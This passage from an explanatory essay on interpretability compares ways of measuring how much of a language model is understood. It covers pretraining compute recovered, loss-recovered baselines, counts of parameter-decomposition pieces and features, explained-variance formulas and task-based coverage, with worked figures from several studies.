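The participants also disagreed about the cause of the missing performance. Nanda suspected that clumsy ablations account for part of it. For example, substituting a mean activation can disturb the scale later layers use to normalise their inputs, or remove one of two heads that normally cancel each other out. Another participant saw no reason to blame the ablation when the explanation itself might be wrong. One could test this by retraining the rest of the model around the explanation, or fitting a linear correction on top of it, and seeing how much of the missing performance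 returns. Nanda was open to this in principle. But retraining can also teach the network to do what the explanation left out, so it would be hard to attribute a good score afterwards to the explanation.

Both sides largely agreed on how far the field was from the target. Nanda said he would be notably less optimistic if he became convinced that 99% was necessary. Rohin Shah, who defended circuit-finding in the comments under *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, conceded there that meaningfully small circuits don't recover 99% of the loss, even on pieces of behaviour.

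### Pretraining compute recovered

One participant in the 2023 dialogue proposed locating an explanation's absolute loss on a curve of loss against training compute. This expresses the comparison with a weaker model as an amount of training compute.

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text. Compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes. Let $L(c)$ be the model's loss on held-out text after a fraction $c$ of its pretraining compute. Pretraining compute recovered is the fraction $c^*$ for which

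$$L(c^*) = L_{\text{expl}}$$

To calculate this measure, a researcher records the loss of checkpoints saved during pretraining, then puts the explanation into the finished model and measures its loss on the same text. The result is the percentage of pretraining compute the original model had used when it reached that loss. If the result is 10%, the model containing the explanation predicts text only as well as the original did a tenth of the way through pretraining.

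Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to GPT-4. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, on the residual stream about five-sixths of the way through the model. The autoencoder had 16 million features and was trained on 40 billion tokens. They then replaced the residual stream at that point with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the remaining layers run as usual. The resulting loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

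In a footnote they also give the conventional score for the same autoencoder, which is 98.2% recovered relative to zero ablation. This is the clearest published example of how much the unit matters, because the two figures differ only in how they express the same loss. A reader who saw only the 98.2% would naturally think that the autoencoder captures nearly everything passing through that layer.

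The autoencoder replaced the activations at only one layer, so the 10% figure does not describe an explanation of GPT-4 as a whole. The team also used contexts of only 64 tokens, which leaves out whatever GPT-4 does with longer documents.

The autoencoders are trained to minimise the squared error of the reconstruction, which corresponds to maximising explained variance. Gao and colleagues found that squared error is an imperfect guide to the language model's loss. At the same squared error, autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the strongest features gave a lower loss than the other designs they tried. A small error in a direction that later layers depend on can raise the loss a lot, while an error in a direction they don't use has no effect on it. So even when explained variance is high, the loss still has to be measured by running the model.

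Larger models also seem harder to cover. When Gao and colleagues held the number of active features fixed, larger models from the GPT-4 family needed larger autoencoders to reach the same squared error. One hope in the 2023 dialogue was that methods which explain a low percentage of small models would explain a higher percentage of big ones. This result suggests the opposite, although it concerns reconstruction error rather than compute.

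For a time, the best score Bushnaq knew of was 10% (*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*). He had found the reconstruction scores in most papers hard to convert, so he couldn't rule out a better one, but he would have been surprised to see even 50% on any model that wasn't tiny. He also suggests a variant that uses parameters instead of compute, by asking how large a model trained on the same number of tokens would have to be to match the explanation's loss. This is useful when a developer has released a family of models in several sizes but no checkpoints.

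### The same losses in three units

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports the compute measure for a much smaller network, a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens and a loss of 2.71 nats. Goodfire splits the model's weights into simple pieces. For each token, a second network estimates how important each piece is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then remove or shrink the less important pieces in various ways and measure the loss.

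The first two columns below are theirs. The other two are calculated from the rounded losses, using as baselines uniform guessing (10.825 nats) and an assumed loss of 5 nats, which stands in for a simple frequency model.

| What stays in the model | Loss (nats) | Pretraining compute recovered | Loss recovered, uniform baseline | Loss recovered, 5-nat baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (original model) | 2.71 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
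| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Important pieces, plus random fractions of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% | 98.4% | 94.3% |
| Pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% | 97.2% | 90.0% |
| Pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% | 97.0% | 89.5% |
| Each piece scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% | 96.5% | 87.8% |
| Pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% | 96.2% | 86.5% |

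For the row at 2.84 nats, the calculation with the uniform baseline is

$$R = \frac{10.825 - 2.84}{10.825 - 2.71} = \frac{7.985}{8.115} \approx 98.4\%$$

and with the 5-nat baseline it is $2.16 / 2.29 \approx 94.3\%$. From the best decomposition to the worst, the compute figure falls by a factor of ten, while loss recovered drops by 4 points with one baseline and 13 with the other.

The reason is the shape of the training curve. An untrained model guesses more or less uniformly, so this one's loss started near 10.8 nats. After 8% of the training compute, the loss was down to 3.02, a drop that made up 96% of the total improvement. The remaining 92% of the compute reduced it by another 0.31 nats. Loss recovered counts every nat equally, but the compute unit weights each improvement by the compute it took, so the late improvements count for much more.

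Most of the nats that take the most compute to gain are probably also the interesting ones. Language models learn common words and short phrases early, and most of the abilities that people care about come later. But some of the late improvement is memorised trivia, which also takes compute.

In this table, the 8% to 12% recovered with the unimportant pieces switched off completely comes closest to measuring how good a model the selected pieces make by themselves. The 26.9% is somewhat generous, because a piece with an importance of zero keeps a random fraction of its strength, half on average, so much of the supposedly irrelevant network is still running. The 82.4% comes from running every piece on every token, without selecting the ones that matter for a given input. It is a useful check on the decomposition because it shows that the pieces add up almost exactly to the original weights.

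A reader of the model's output would miss most of this. Bushnaq and colleagues compared texts generated under the different settings and found them similar to the original model's in most cases. A drop from 100% to around 10% of the compute is hard to notice in a few paragraphs from a model this small.

Bushnaq and colleagues note that their 8% to 27% compares favourably with the 10% for GPT-4, given that they decomposed all the layers and Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at only one. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4 is a much larger model and reconstructing one of its layers may differ greatly in difficulty from reconstructing a four-layer network. Bushnaq and colleagues also warn in a footnote that the comparison assumes both models were trained about equally efficiently.

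### Limits of the compute unit

That warning deserves some arithmetic, because the same gap in loss can convert into very different shares of compute. Near the end of training, a loss curve often looks roughly like

$$L(c) = L_{\text{floor}} + r\,c^{-\beta}$$

where $r$ is the part of the final loss that unlimited further training of the same model could remove. Suppose that $\beta = 0.3$ and that an explanation adds 0.1 nats to the loss. If $r = 0.5$, the explanation recovers

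$$c^* = \left(1 + \frac{0.1}{0.5}\right)^{-1/0.3} \approx 54\%$$

of the compute. If the developer had trained the model for much longer, so that only $r = 0.1$ remained, the same 0.1 nats would leave just 10%. Developers often train small models far beyond the most efficient point, to make them cheap to run for their quality. Explanations of such models will score lower in this unit for no fault of their own.

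The curve also has two versions, which can differ considerably. Bushnaq and colleagues take it from the model's own training run. Gao and colleagues refer to the compute needed to train a model of comparable loss, which suggests a separate, smaller model trained well from start to finish. A checkpoint from the middle of a large run is usually worse than a finished model that took the same compute, because the developer chose the size and learning-rate schedule for the full run. The large run therefore usually needs more compute to reach a given loss, and the same explanation gets a higher percentage from its curve. Anyone who reports compute recovered should say which curve they used.

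Getting a curve is often the main obstacle. The developer may have one, but an outside auditor usually doesn't and has to estimate it from smaller models. Even with a curve, the measure applies only to pretraining. Developers train chat models further on conversations and with reinforcement learning, which can raise their loss on web text while making them more useful. A pretraining curve can't be used to measure how much of that later training an explanation accounts for.

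The unit is also very sensitive to small errors near 100%. In Goodfire's table, a difference of about 0.01 nats separates 82.4% from the full model, but the published losses have only two decimals, so the true difference could be anything up to 0.02 nats. That uncertainty is about a quarter of a percentage point for loss recovered with a uniform baseline, but could be tens of points in compute. Researchers working in this range need a large evaluation set, and should run the original and modified models on exactly the same tokens so that most of the sampling noise cancels.

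The compute figure doesn't measure legibility either. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary, which could assign each activation its own feature. It would reconstruct the activations perfectly and so recover 100% of the compute, but the features would have no structure to learn from. Bushnaq and colleagues treat good reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful decomposition.

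The biggest limitation is that equal loss doesn't mean equal errors. Imagine a text in which two continuations, A and B, are equally common. A model gives A 80% and B 20%, and an explanation of it gives A 20% and B 80%. Both have the same average loss,

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln 0.8 + \ln 0.2) \approx 0.92 \text{ nats}$$

so the explanation recovers all of the loss and all of the compute, although it favours the opposite answer every time. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.83 nats, which exposes the disagreement at once. Gao and colleagues measure KL divergence alongside the loss, and it costs almost nothing extra, since both come from the same runs of the model.

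Comparison with a weaker model likewise shows how much performance is lost, but not which abilities are missing. A checkpoint from a tenth of the way through training lacks whatever the model learns late. A finished model with an autoencoder in one layer may still have many of those abilities and lose performance through small errors spread over all its predictions, or it may predict ordinary text well and fail completely at one task. "Ten per cent of GPT-4's compute" fits all three cases. A behaviour too rare to affect the average loss can be missing at any percentage.

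## Counting parameters, components and features

A loss figure measures how well an explanation predicts text, but it doesn't show which parts of the network nobody has looked at yet. Someone who wants to reverse-engineer a whole model needs to know that, so they have to measure understanding as a fraction of the network's parts. "We understand 30% of this network" would then mean that researchers can point to 30% of its parts and say what each one contributes, though it is difficult to decide what counts as a part.

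### Why raw parameters and neurons are poor units

Everyone agrees how many parameters a network has, but a single parameter means very little alone. Suppose a neuron outputs zero when its input is negative and passes positive inputs through unchanged. Doubling the weights and bias that feed this neuron and halving the weights that carry its output onward changes all these numbers but leaves the network's behavior exactly the same. Understanding a network means understanding how its parameters work together, which a count of individual parameters can't capture.

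A neuron has a clearer role than a parameter, but it often has more than one. Suppose a neuron responds to French text and to semicolons, and a researcher has explained only the response to French. The explanation might count as covering half of the neuron, the share of its activity that French text causes, or the share of its effect on the output that comes from this response. There is no standard way to choose among these measures.

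Attention heads often present the reverse problem, because several heads can share one function. In the four-layer language model that Goodfire analysed, one head in the second layer attends mostly to the previous token, a well-known type of head. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to a pair of simple pieces of the weights that span several heads. Removing the pair's contribution eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head of that layer that had attended to them strongly. A researcher who counted only the obvious head would have missed the rest of the mechanism.

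Some parameters also help to store memorised texts, and others have effects that serve no purpose at all.

### Interference weights

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap creates accidental connections between unrelated features. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) identified such connections in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters.

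They first rewrote the model in terms of virtual weights. A virtual weight is the direct effect of one interpretable unit (a token, a position, a feature or a possible output) on another. The model has 4,096 tokens in its vocabulary, so the direct path from the current token to the next one has about 16.8 million virtual weights. But this path runs through a residual stream with only 256 dimensions and has only about 2.1 million parameters. Training therefore can't set each virtual weight separately, and some end up with values that don't reflect any pattern in the data.

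For example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" favours "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Any effect this weight has makes the prediction worse, but other paths usually outweigh it, so it does little damage.

Turner and colleagues scored each virtual weight on effectiveness, an estimate of how much the output distribution would change without the weight, and helpfulness, the average rise in loss from removing it. A weight's size alone predicted neither score well. Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1.

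This creates an easy way to inflate a coverage figure. An analyst who shows that 70% of the virtual weights hardly matter could report 70% of them as accounted for, without having explained anything the model does. It makes more sense to leave these weights out of the denominator, but then someone has to decide where to cut. Turner and colleagues found a continuum of effectiveness with no gap between the weights that matter and those that don't. The number left to explain depends heavily on the cut:

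| Virtual weights to keep | Share of all virtual weights | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight that helps on average | 47.6% | 158 million |
| Enough for 99% of the total helpfulness | 13.6% | 45 million |
| Enough for 90% of the total helpfulness | 2.43% | 8 million |

The shares are estimates from a random sample of 7,765 weights, each removed alone. Removing many at once could have a different effect. Even the smallest number is well above the model's 2.9 million parameters, because the rewriting produced 331 million virtual weights. Turner and colleagues suspect that choosing better units would simplify the model more than improving how the virtual weights are filtered.

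### Splitting the weights into simple pieces

Goodfire's method, adversarial parameter decomposition, looks for better units in a model's weights. It searches for pieces of the weights that can be removed without changing the prediction whenever a prompt doesn't need them. In the example from Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a model's weights may encode that Paris is the capital of France, and it should be possible to remove this knowledge when the prompt is about something else.

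It works as follows:

1. **Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces**, the parameter subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

A rank-one piece measures how far the incoming activation points along one direction, $v_c$, and writes that amount along another direction, $u_c$. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns. The pieces and a leftover term add up exactly to the original matrix, and training keeps the leftover term small.

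2. **Estimate the importance of each piece for each token.** A second network reads the model's activations and gives every piece a number $g$ between 0 (removable here) and 1 (necessary here).

3. **Weaken the unimportant pieces.** Each piece runs at a strength of

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r$$

where $r$ is between 0 and 1. A piece with $g = 1$ always runs in full, and a piece with $g = 0$ can have any strength. With $g = 0.2$ and $r = 0.5$, the strength is 0.6.

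4. **Choose $r$ both at random and adversarially.** In the adversarial version, an optimiser looks for the values of $r$ that damage the output most. Training then adjusts the pieces and the importance network to keep the KL divergence from the original model small in both cases.

5. **Penalise importance.** One penalty keeps down the number of important pieces per token. Another falls more heavily on pieces that are important often, which encourages training to split a piece that does two unrelated jobs.

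The fourth step keeps random or adversarial amounts of the unimportant pieces running because, as Bushnaq and colleagues explain, switching them all off together would be too weak a test. One could invent a separate piece for every training text, built to reproduce the model's output on that text, and call it important only there. These pieces would pass the weaker test perfectly, but they would be a lookup table with no connection to how the model works. Under the fourth step, they would interfere with each other and their output would no longer match the model's.

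The importance network is itself an unexplained model. Its published dimensions imply roughly half a billion parameters, compared with 67 million in the model it helps to explain. It can also use later tokens in the text, which the original model can't. So the decomposition produces simple pieces but relies on a complicated rule to determine which ones matter on a new input.

### A thousand pieces against three totals

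Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces. Of these, 9,972 were "alive", meaning their average importance was above one in a million. At a typical token, the model used 205 pieces, or 2.1% of those alive.

Suppose that researchers have studied 1,000 pieces closely enough to count them as explained:

| Denominator | Total | What 1,000 explained pieces come to |
|---|---|---|
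| All pieces that the method had room for | 38,912 | 2.6% |
| Pieces alive on the training distribution | 9,972 | 10.0% |
| Pieces in use at a typical token | 205 | Anything from almost 0% to almost 100%, depending on which pieces they are |

The researchers chose the first total before training, and nearly three-quarters of its pieces are unused. Adding a thousand more unused pieces would lower coverage without changing the model. The second total is a better measure of how much there is to study.

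The third total can't serve as a simple denominator, because 1,000 divided by 205 is 488%. One has to ask how many of the pieces in use at each token are among the explained ones. If $f_c$ is the share of tokens at which piece $c$ is important, coverage by use is

$$C_{\text{use}} = \frac{\sum_{c \in \text{explained}} f_c}{\sum_{c} f_c}$$

and the bottom sum is 205. A random 1,000 of the alive pieces would give about 10% again. A thousand pieces that each matter at one token in 100,000 would add up to 0.01 of a piece per token, or 0.005%. At the other extreme, the two previous-token pieces are important at 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. These two are 0.02% of the alive pieces but make up about 1% of all use.

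The choice also changes how much credit a researcher gets for finishing a layer. All four layers have the same number of parameters, but the shares of alive pieces and of use differ widely:

| Layer | Share of decomposed parameters | Share of alive pieces | Share of pieces in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25% | 37.2% | 21.8% |
| Second | 25% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Third | 25% | 19.5% | 24.1% |
| Fourth | 25% | 34.8% | 44.9% |

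A team that wanted a high figure quickly could explain the second layer, which has only 848 alive pieces, and report that it understands a quarter of the decomposed parameters.

Bushnaq and colleagues did not decompose the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and vectors back into token scores. The 24 matrices they did decompose hold about 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters, so explaining every piece of the decomposition would cover 42% of the parameters.

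The numerator, the number of pieces explained, is at least as uncertain as the denominator. Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model write a label of about eight words for each of the 10,000 most frequently active pieces. If a label counts as an explanation, coverage of the alive pieces is already close to 100%. But the labels can omit important behaviour, such as the tendency of two pieces in the second layer to activate just after the first token of a text. Bushnaq and colleagues also say they explored only a small number of the model's behaviours.

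A list of pieces also doesn't explain how they interact. The 205 pieces in use at a token form 20,910 possible pairs. Most of these pairs probably don't matter, but working out what the model does with a text requires finding the ones that do. Bushnaq and colleagues drew graphs of how strongly pieces influence each other, but they describe their explanations as incomplete because nobody could calculate the model's output from such a graph alone.

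### Stronger tests of the unused pieces

The count of 205 relies on the claim that the other pieces don't matter at that token. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by giving the adversary more steps to find a harmful combination. The adversary could weaken only pieces that the importance network had marked as at least partly removable, and it had to use the same settings for all 128 texts in a batch.

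| Steps the adversary takes | KL divergence from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A uniform guess over this model's vocabulary can never be more than 10.8 nats from the original distribution, so at 160 steps the ablated model is much worse than a uniform guess. It gives almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the original, even though the adversary has changed only supposedly unimportant parts.

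Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to ablation is too much to ask, though the lack of it seems to invalidate the count. Suppose a model has a thousand inactive circuits, and each adds a little noise to the output. Half of the noise pushes one way and half the other, so it cancels. An adversary could remove just the circuits that push one way, and the remaining noise would add up to a large error. One could still reasonably say that the model wasn't using any of those circuits. They suggest asking for robustness to the ablations that someone might want to carry out, such as removing a model's knowledge of biology, but admit that they have no fully satisfying rule for how much robustness is enough.

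That is a fair defence against the result at 320 steps. It is weaker at 20 steps, where the divergence of 0.83 is about four times the 0.2 that Shilov and colleagues allow in their sufficiency test. Bushnaq and colleagues also think their method could become substantially more robust. The number of pieces in use is therefore only as reliable as the test used to identify them, and a stricter test would probably count more pieces as used.

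### How much of a network one prediction uses

The figure of two per cent of the alive pieces per token suggests that a model uses only a small part of itself at a time, which would make explaining a prediction a small job even in a huge network. *Sparse or Dense?* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about 13 language models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters.

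They treated each model as a graph. Its edges are the vector that an attention head carries from one token to another, the output of a whole MLP layer at one token, and the residual stream's connections between layers. For each of 5,000 short passages from Wikipedia, they kept only the edges whose vectors were larger than some threshold, set the rest to zero, and compared the next-token distribution $p$ with the reduced graph's distribution $q$:

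$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_v |p(v) - q(v)|$$

This distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The error fell roughly in a straight line as Kervadec and colleagues kept more edges. If a small part of the graph did all the computation, the error would have dropped sharply once that part was included. In one model with 7 billion parameters, keeping 30% of the graph was often enough to preserve the most likely token but reproduced little of the rest of the distribution.

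The area under the error curve gives each passage a density between 0 and 1, where a high value means that the model needs most of the graph. Densities centred on the middle of the range but varied a lot. One passage that ended just after "Then", the first word of a new sentence, scored 0.8. Passage densities were correlated across models, at 0.48 on average, and were higher when the next word was rare. An analyst who starts with the predictions that are easiest to isolate may therefore explain mostly predictions of common words.

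The two results contradict each other less than they seem to, because they use different units. Kervadec and colleagues' graph treats an MLP layer as a single edge, even if few of its neurons matter. In a model with 32 attention heads per layer, the twentieth token has 640 attention edges and one MLP edge in each layer, so "thirty per cent of the graph" mostly describes attention. In a standard transformer, however, the MLP holds about two-thirds of the layer's parameters.

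The standards of accuracy also differ. With only the 205 pieces running, Goodfire's model has the same loss as it did after about 12% of its training compute, so some of the apparent sparsity comes from accepting a worse model. Kervadec and colleagues require their graphs to preserve the whole output distribution, but their method of choosing edges is crude. An edge with a large vector isn't always important, and setting an edge to zero can disturb the network in ways that replacing it with its average wouldn't. They acknowledge that a better method might find smaller graphs.

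### Why the number of features isn't fixed

Features are meant to avoid the problem of neurons that have several functions, but nobody knows how many features a model has. The designer of a sparse autoencoder or transcoder chooses how many it can have. Gao and colleagues gave their GPT-4 autoencoder 16 million, and Ameisen and colleagues used 10 million for a much smaller model.

Larger dictionaries add features that smaller ones missed, but they also split existing features, so the total may not settle as dictionaries grow. A small dictionary might have one feature for numbers, while a larger one has separate features for years, prices and page numbers. The separate features make the reconstruction more accurate.

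Bushnaq and colleagues compared this with parameter decomposition on the same four-layer model. They trained transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features, and nearly all the features were alive in both. In the smaller of two ordinary transcoders, 57% of the features had more than one close match in the larger one, a sign of splitting. They then varied the number of pieces in the parameter decomposition from half to four times the original. The number of live pieces stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and only 2.7% of the pieces in the smallest version had several matches in the largest.

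So 1,000 explained features would be 25% of the smaller transcoder's total and 3% of the larger one's, while 1,000 explained pieces would be about 15% at any capacity. This is a strong argument for parameter decomposition for someone who wants a stable denominator.

It has limits, however. The comparison counted a piece as alive if it activated at least once in a million tokens, whereas the earlier total of 9,972 used average importance. Changing the rule can turn 10% coverage into 15%. Bushnaq and colleagues also repeated the decomposition from a different random starting point and looked for the closest match to each piece. The directions that the pieces read and write had an average similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.81 for features from ordinary per-layer transcoders. A new run may therefore produce a similar number of pieces but not the same ones, and a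 thousand explanations written for the first run won't all carry over. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters, since a network may have many equally valid decompositions.

A feature count also leaves out whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides this remainder into missing features, linear error and nonlinear error. The nonlinear part is harder for further autoencoders to learn and seems to contain fewer missing features, so enlarging the dictionary may not remove it. Even if researchers explained every feature, this part of the activations would remain unexplained.

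### Two formulas for explained variance

Explained variance is the usual way to measure how much a dictionary leaves out. For activation vectors $x_n$ with average $\mu$ and reconstructions $\hat{x}_n$, the standard definition is

$$EV_A = 1 - \frac{\sum_n \lVert x_n - \hat{x}_n \rVert^2}{\sum_n \lVert x_n - \mu \rVert^2}$$

Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, warned in a forum post that two widely used tools calculated something else under the same name. They took the ratio for each vector first and then averaged:

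$$EV_B = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \frac{\lVert x_n - \hat{x}_n \rVert^2}{\lVert x_n - \mu \rVert^2}$$

In terms of the general coverage template, the credit for each vector is the same in both formulas but the weights differ. $EV_A$ weights a vector by its squared distance from the average, while $EV_B$ weights all vectors equally. Take two vectors with squared distances of 1 and 100, and squared reconstruction errors of 0.5 and 10. The reconstruction explains 50% of the first and 90% of the second, so

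$$EV_A = 1 - \frac{10.5}{101} \approx 89.6\%, \qquad EV_B = \frac{50\% + 90\%}{2} = 70\%$$

The difference between the formulas had distorted one of Heimersheim's own experiments before another forum user, Josh Engels, pointed it out. Heimersheim was testing whether sparse autoencoders do better than plain clustering, which replaces each activation with one of a few thousand typical values. He scored the clusters with the first formula but took the autoencoders' scores from a site that used the second. On a small model, this made clustering seem to explain up to 90% of the variance, which only autoencoders with more than 100 active features matched. With the same formula for both, clustering explained 72% to 87%, about as much as basic autoencoders and less than the better ones, which often passed 90%.

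Within one layer, the two measures were roughly proportional, so researchers can use either to rank autoencoders as long as they all use the same one. The ratio between the measures changed from layer to layer, so there is no simple conversion between them.

Even after the correction, a method that sorts activations into a few thousand bins can explain more than 80% of the variance without identifying any features that combine. Heimersheim doesn't treat this result as evidence for or against autoencoders, but it means that a score in this range can't show that a model's activations consist of the features in a dictionary.

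*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark covering hundreds of autoencoders, found that dictionaries with better scores on the usual proxy metrics are not reliably more useful in practice. One design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, scored slightly worse than others on those metrics but was substantially better at separating different features, and its advantage grew as the autoencoders got larger.

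## Counting tasks and capabilities

A developer who uses a model to write code or answer medical questions has little use for a count of features. The developer needs to know whether anyone understands how the model does those particular jobs, which calls for a different unit:

$$C = \frac{\text{number of tasks with a known mechanism}}{\text{number of tasks on the list}}$$

A task is a kind of problem that people define through examples, each pairing an input with a correct output. To measure the fraction of tasks with a known mechanism, researchers need a rule for when a mechanism counts as known. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the usual rule, in which researchers ablate everything outside a circuit and accept the circuit if it keeps at least 80% of the model's performance on new examples. This tests only whether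 the circuit is sufficient for the task, so a stricter count would also require someone to describe what the circuit's parts do.

The denominator causes more trouble, because the result depends on how finely the list divides the model's abilities. Suppose a list has ten tasks and researchers have explained four of them. One of the unexplained tasks is writing code, and someone replaces it with eleven subtasks, one for each of eleven programming languages:

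$$\frac{4}{10} = 40\% \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \frac{4}{10 - 1 + 11} = \frac{4}{20} = 20\%$$

Coverage has halved, although the researchers understand exactly as much as before. If they had instead split one of the explained tasks into eleven, and the explanation held for every part, coverage would have risen to 14/20, or 70%.

Weights can prevent this. If each programming language counts for one-eleventh of a task, coverage goes back to 40%, and adjusting the weight to the number of languages keeps it there. But this only preserves the balance among the original ten entries, which were also somebody's choice.

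### Tasks that people name

The quickest way to get a list is to take the tasks that interpretability researchers already study. Rai and colleagues used four standard ones:

- naming the person who receives something, as in the earlier sentence about Mary and John;
- entity binding, where the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in one of them;
- addition with small numbers;
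- continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

These tasks are popular partly because they are convenient. Their answers are short, and researchers study a task only in models that already do it reasonably well. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) similarly complain in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* that the field's benchmarks test methods in simple or synthetic settings and so reveal little about frontier models. When a high share of the tasks on such a list are understood, this mostly shows that researchers have finished the tasks they picked.

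The benchmarks that developers use to compare models are closer to real work, but a model can reach a correct answer through a reliable method or a fragile shortcut. Štefánik and colleagues built a competition around this difference. Entrants get a model, a difficult mathematics problem it solved and a type of change to the problem, and predict whether the model will still get the changed versions right. In early tests on a model with 8 billion parameters, a simple classifier that read the model's activations was right 58% of the time and one based on signs of the model's confidence was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If it is this hard to tell whether a model has a stable method for a problem, naming a benchmark is a poor way to identify a mechanism.

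Even a simple task can involve several mechanisms, and the usual test doesn't reveal them. Rai and colleagues mixed addition and entity binding in equal parts and searched Llama-3.1-8B for one circuit that handled both, keeping 5% of the model's connections. The circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, where 1 matches the full model. Circuits found using each task alone did no better on their own tasks (0.92 and 0.60) and failed on each other's (0.12 and −0.17). The mixed circuit's connections came almost entirely from those two circuits, so it probably contained two mechanisms, though a researcher who saw only its scores could have mistaken it for a single one.

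They then made 32 variants of the four tasks by changing details such as the sentence structure or the number of people. For 136 pairs of variants across three models, they checked whether the circuit from one variant worked about as well on the second variant as the second variant's own circuit.

| Task | Pairs of variants | Pairs where both circuits transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 21 | 3 (14%) |
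| Entity binding | 101 | 28 (28%) |
| Addition | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 (100%) |
| All pairs | 136 | 43 (32%) |

The overall figure of 32% mostly reflects entity binding, which supplies three-quarters of the pairs. Weighting the four tasks equally gives 50%, so this study's headline number depends on how finely its list divides each task.

In one model, a circuit for retrieving the first item in the list of boxes scored 0.93 on questions about that item but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A team that studied only the first position could report that it had explained entity binding.

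A failed transfer doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ. In 86 of the pairs, only one of the two circuits transferred, which could mean that one mechanism contains the other. Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs where neither transferred as their strongest evidence. They conclude that researchers should define a circuit's boundaries by the computation, not by the name of the task. For a coverage figure, one could merge two variants into a single entry only if their circuits transfer both ways, which would at least be a rule that another team could apply.

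### Clusters found inside the model

Another approach is to derive the list from the model. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) conjecture that what a network learns comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta, each a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill. If they are right, understanding a network means listing its quanta and working out how each one operates, and the list would be the natural denominator.

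Michaud and colleagues find quanta by comparing gradients. The gradient of the loss on a token shows how a small change to each parameter would affect the prediction of that token. If two predictions depend on the same part of the network, their gradients should point in similar directions. They computed the gradients for 10,000 tokens in the smallest Pythia model, measured the angle between every pair and grouped the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm. One group contained predictions of the next number in a series, even though the numbers differed.

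Many of the groups made sense, but the researchers had to choose how many the algorithm would produce. They used 400 for their examples and acknowledged that the right number was unclear. They also included only tokens on which the model's loss was below 0.1 nats, meaning it gave the right answer a probability above 90%. Many of these are the easy predictions that already dominate a count of tokens, so the list leaves out most of what is difficult for the model.

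The method also assigns each token to one group. Michaud and colleagues think this is probably unrealistic, because the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes, which suggests that several quanta contribute to each prediction. They also admit that learning may not be discrete. In that case, there would be no correct number of tasks.

Even if quanta exist, counting them could be a poor measure of how much they are used. In the theory, the $k$-th most common quantum is used with frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the way loss falls with model size in the Pythia family implies that $\alpha$ is about 0.083. If there were infinitely many quanta and each prediction used one, the thousand most common would account for about 46% of all uses, and the million most common for only about 70%.

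In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) produced thousands of circuits automatically, without anyone naming a task. They clustered texts by the activations or gradients of Pythia-70M, then searched for a circuit of sparse autoencoder features behind each cluster. Counting a cluster as understood once it has a circuit would make coverage of this list 100% by construction. But most of the circuits have no labels, and Marks and colleagues call evaluating the clusters and circuits an open problem.

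When they did inspect two clusters closely, each combined several mechanisms. In a cluster about continuing sequences, some features supported counting upwards in general, while others recognised one narrow pattern, such as a repeated "A" that had earlier come before a 3. Circuits small enough for people to read may also fail the usual test. For a grammar task, Marks and colleagues limited a circuit to 86 nodes so that they could annotate all of it, and it reproduced only 21% of the model's performance.

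Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, group tokens by a related measure, which estimates how each attention head would respond if a particular token became more common in the training data. They found 510 clusters in Pythia-14M, and about half matched a sparse autoencoder feature from a larger model. With the same procedure, they found only 241 to 358 clusters in larger Pythia models. The larger models are very unlikely to have fewer skills, and Gordon and colleagues suspect that the method becomes noisier as models get larger. Using the number of clusters as a denominator would therefore make the larger models seem easier to cover only because fewer clusters were found in them.

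The clusters also vary widely in size. One for prepositions has 7,071 examples and one for dashes has 60, yet each would count as one task.

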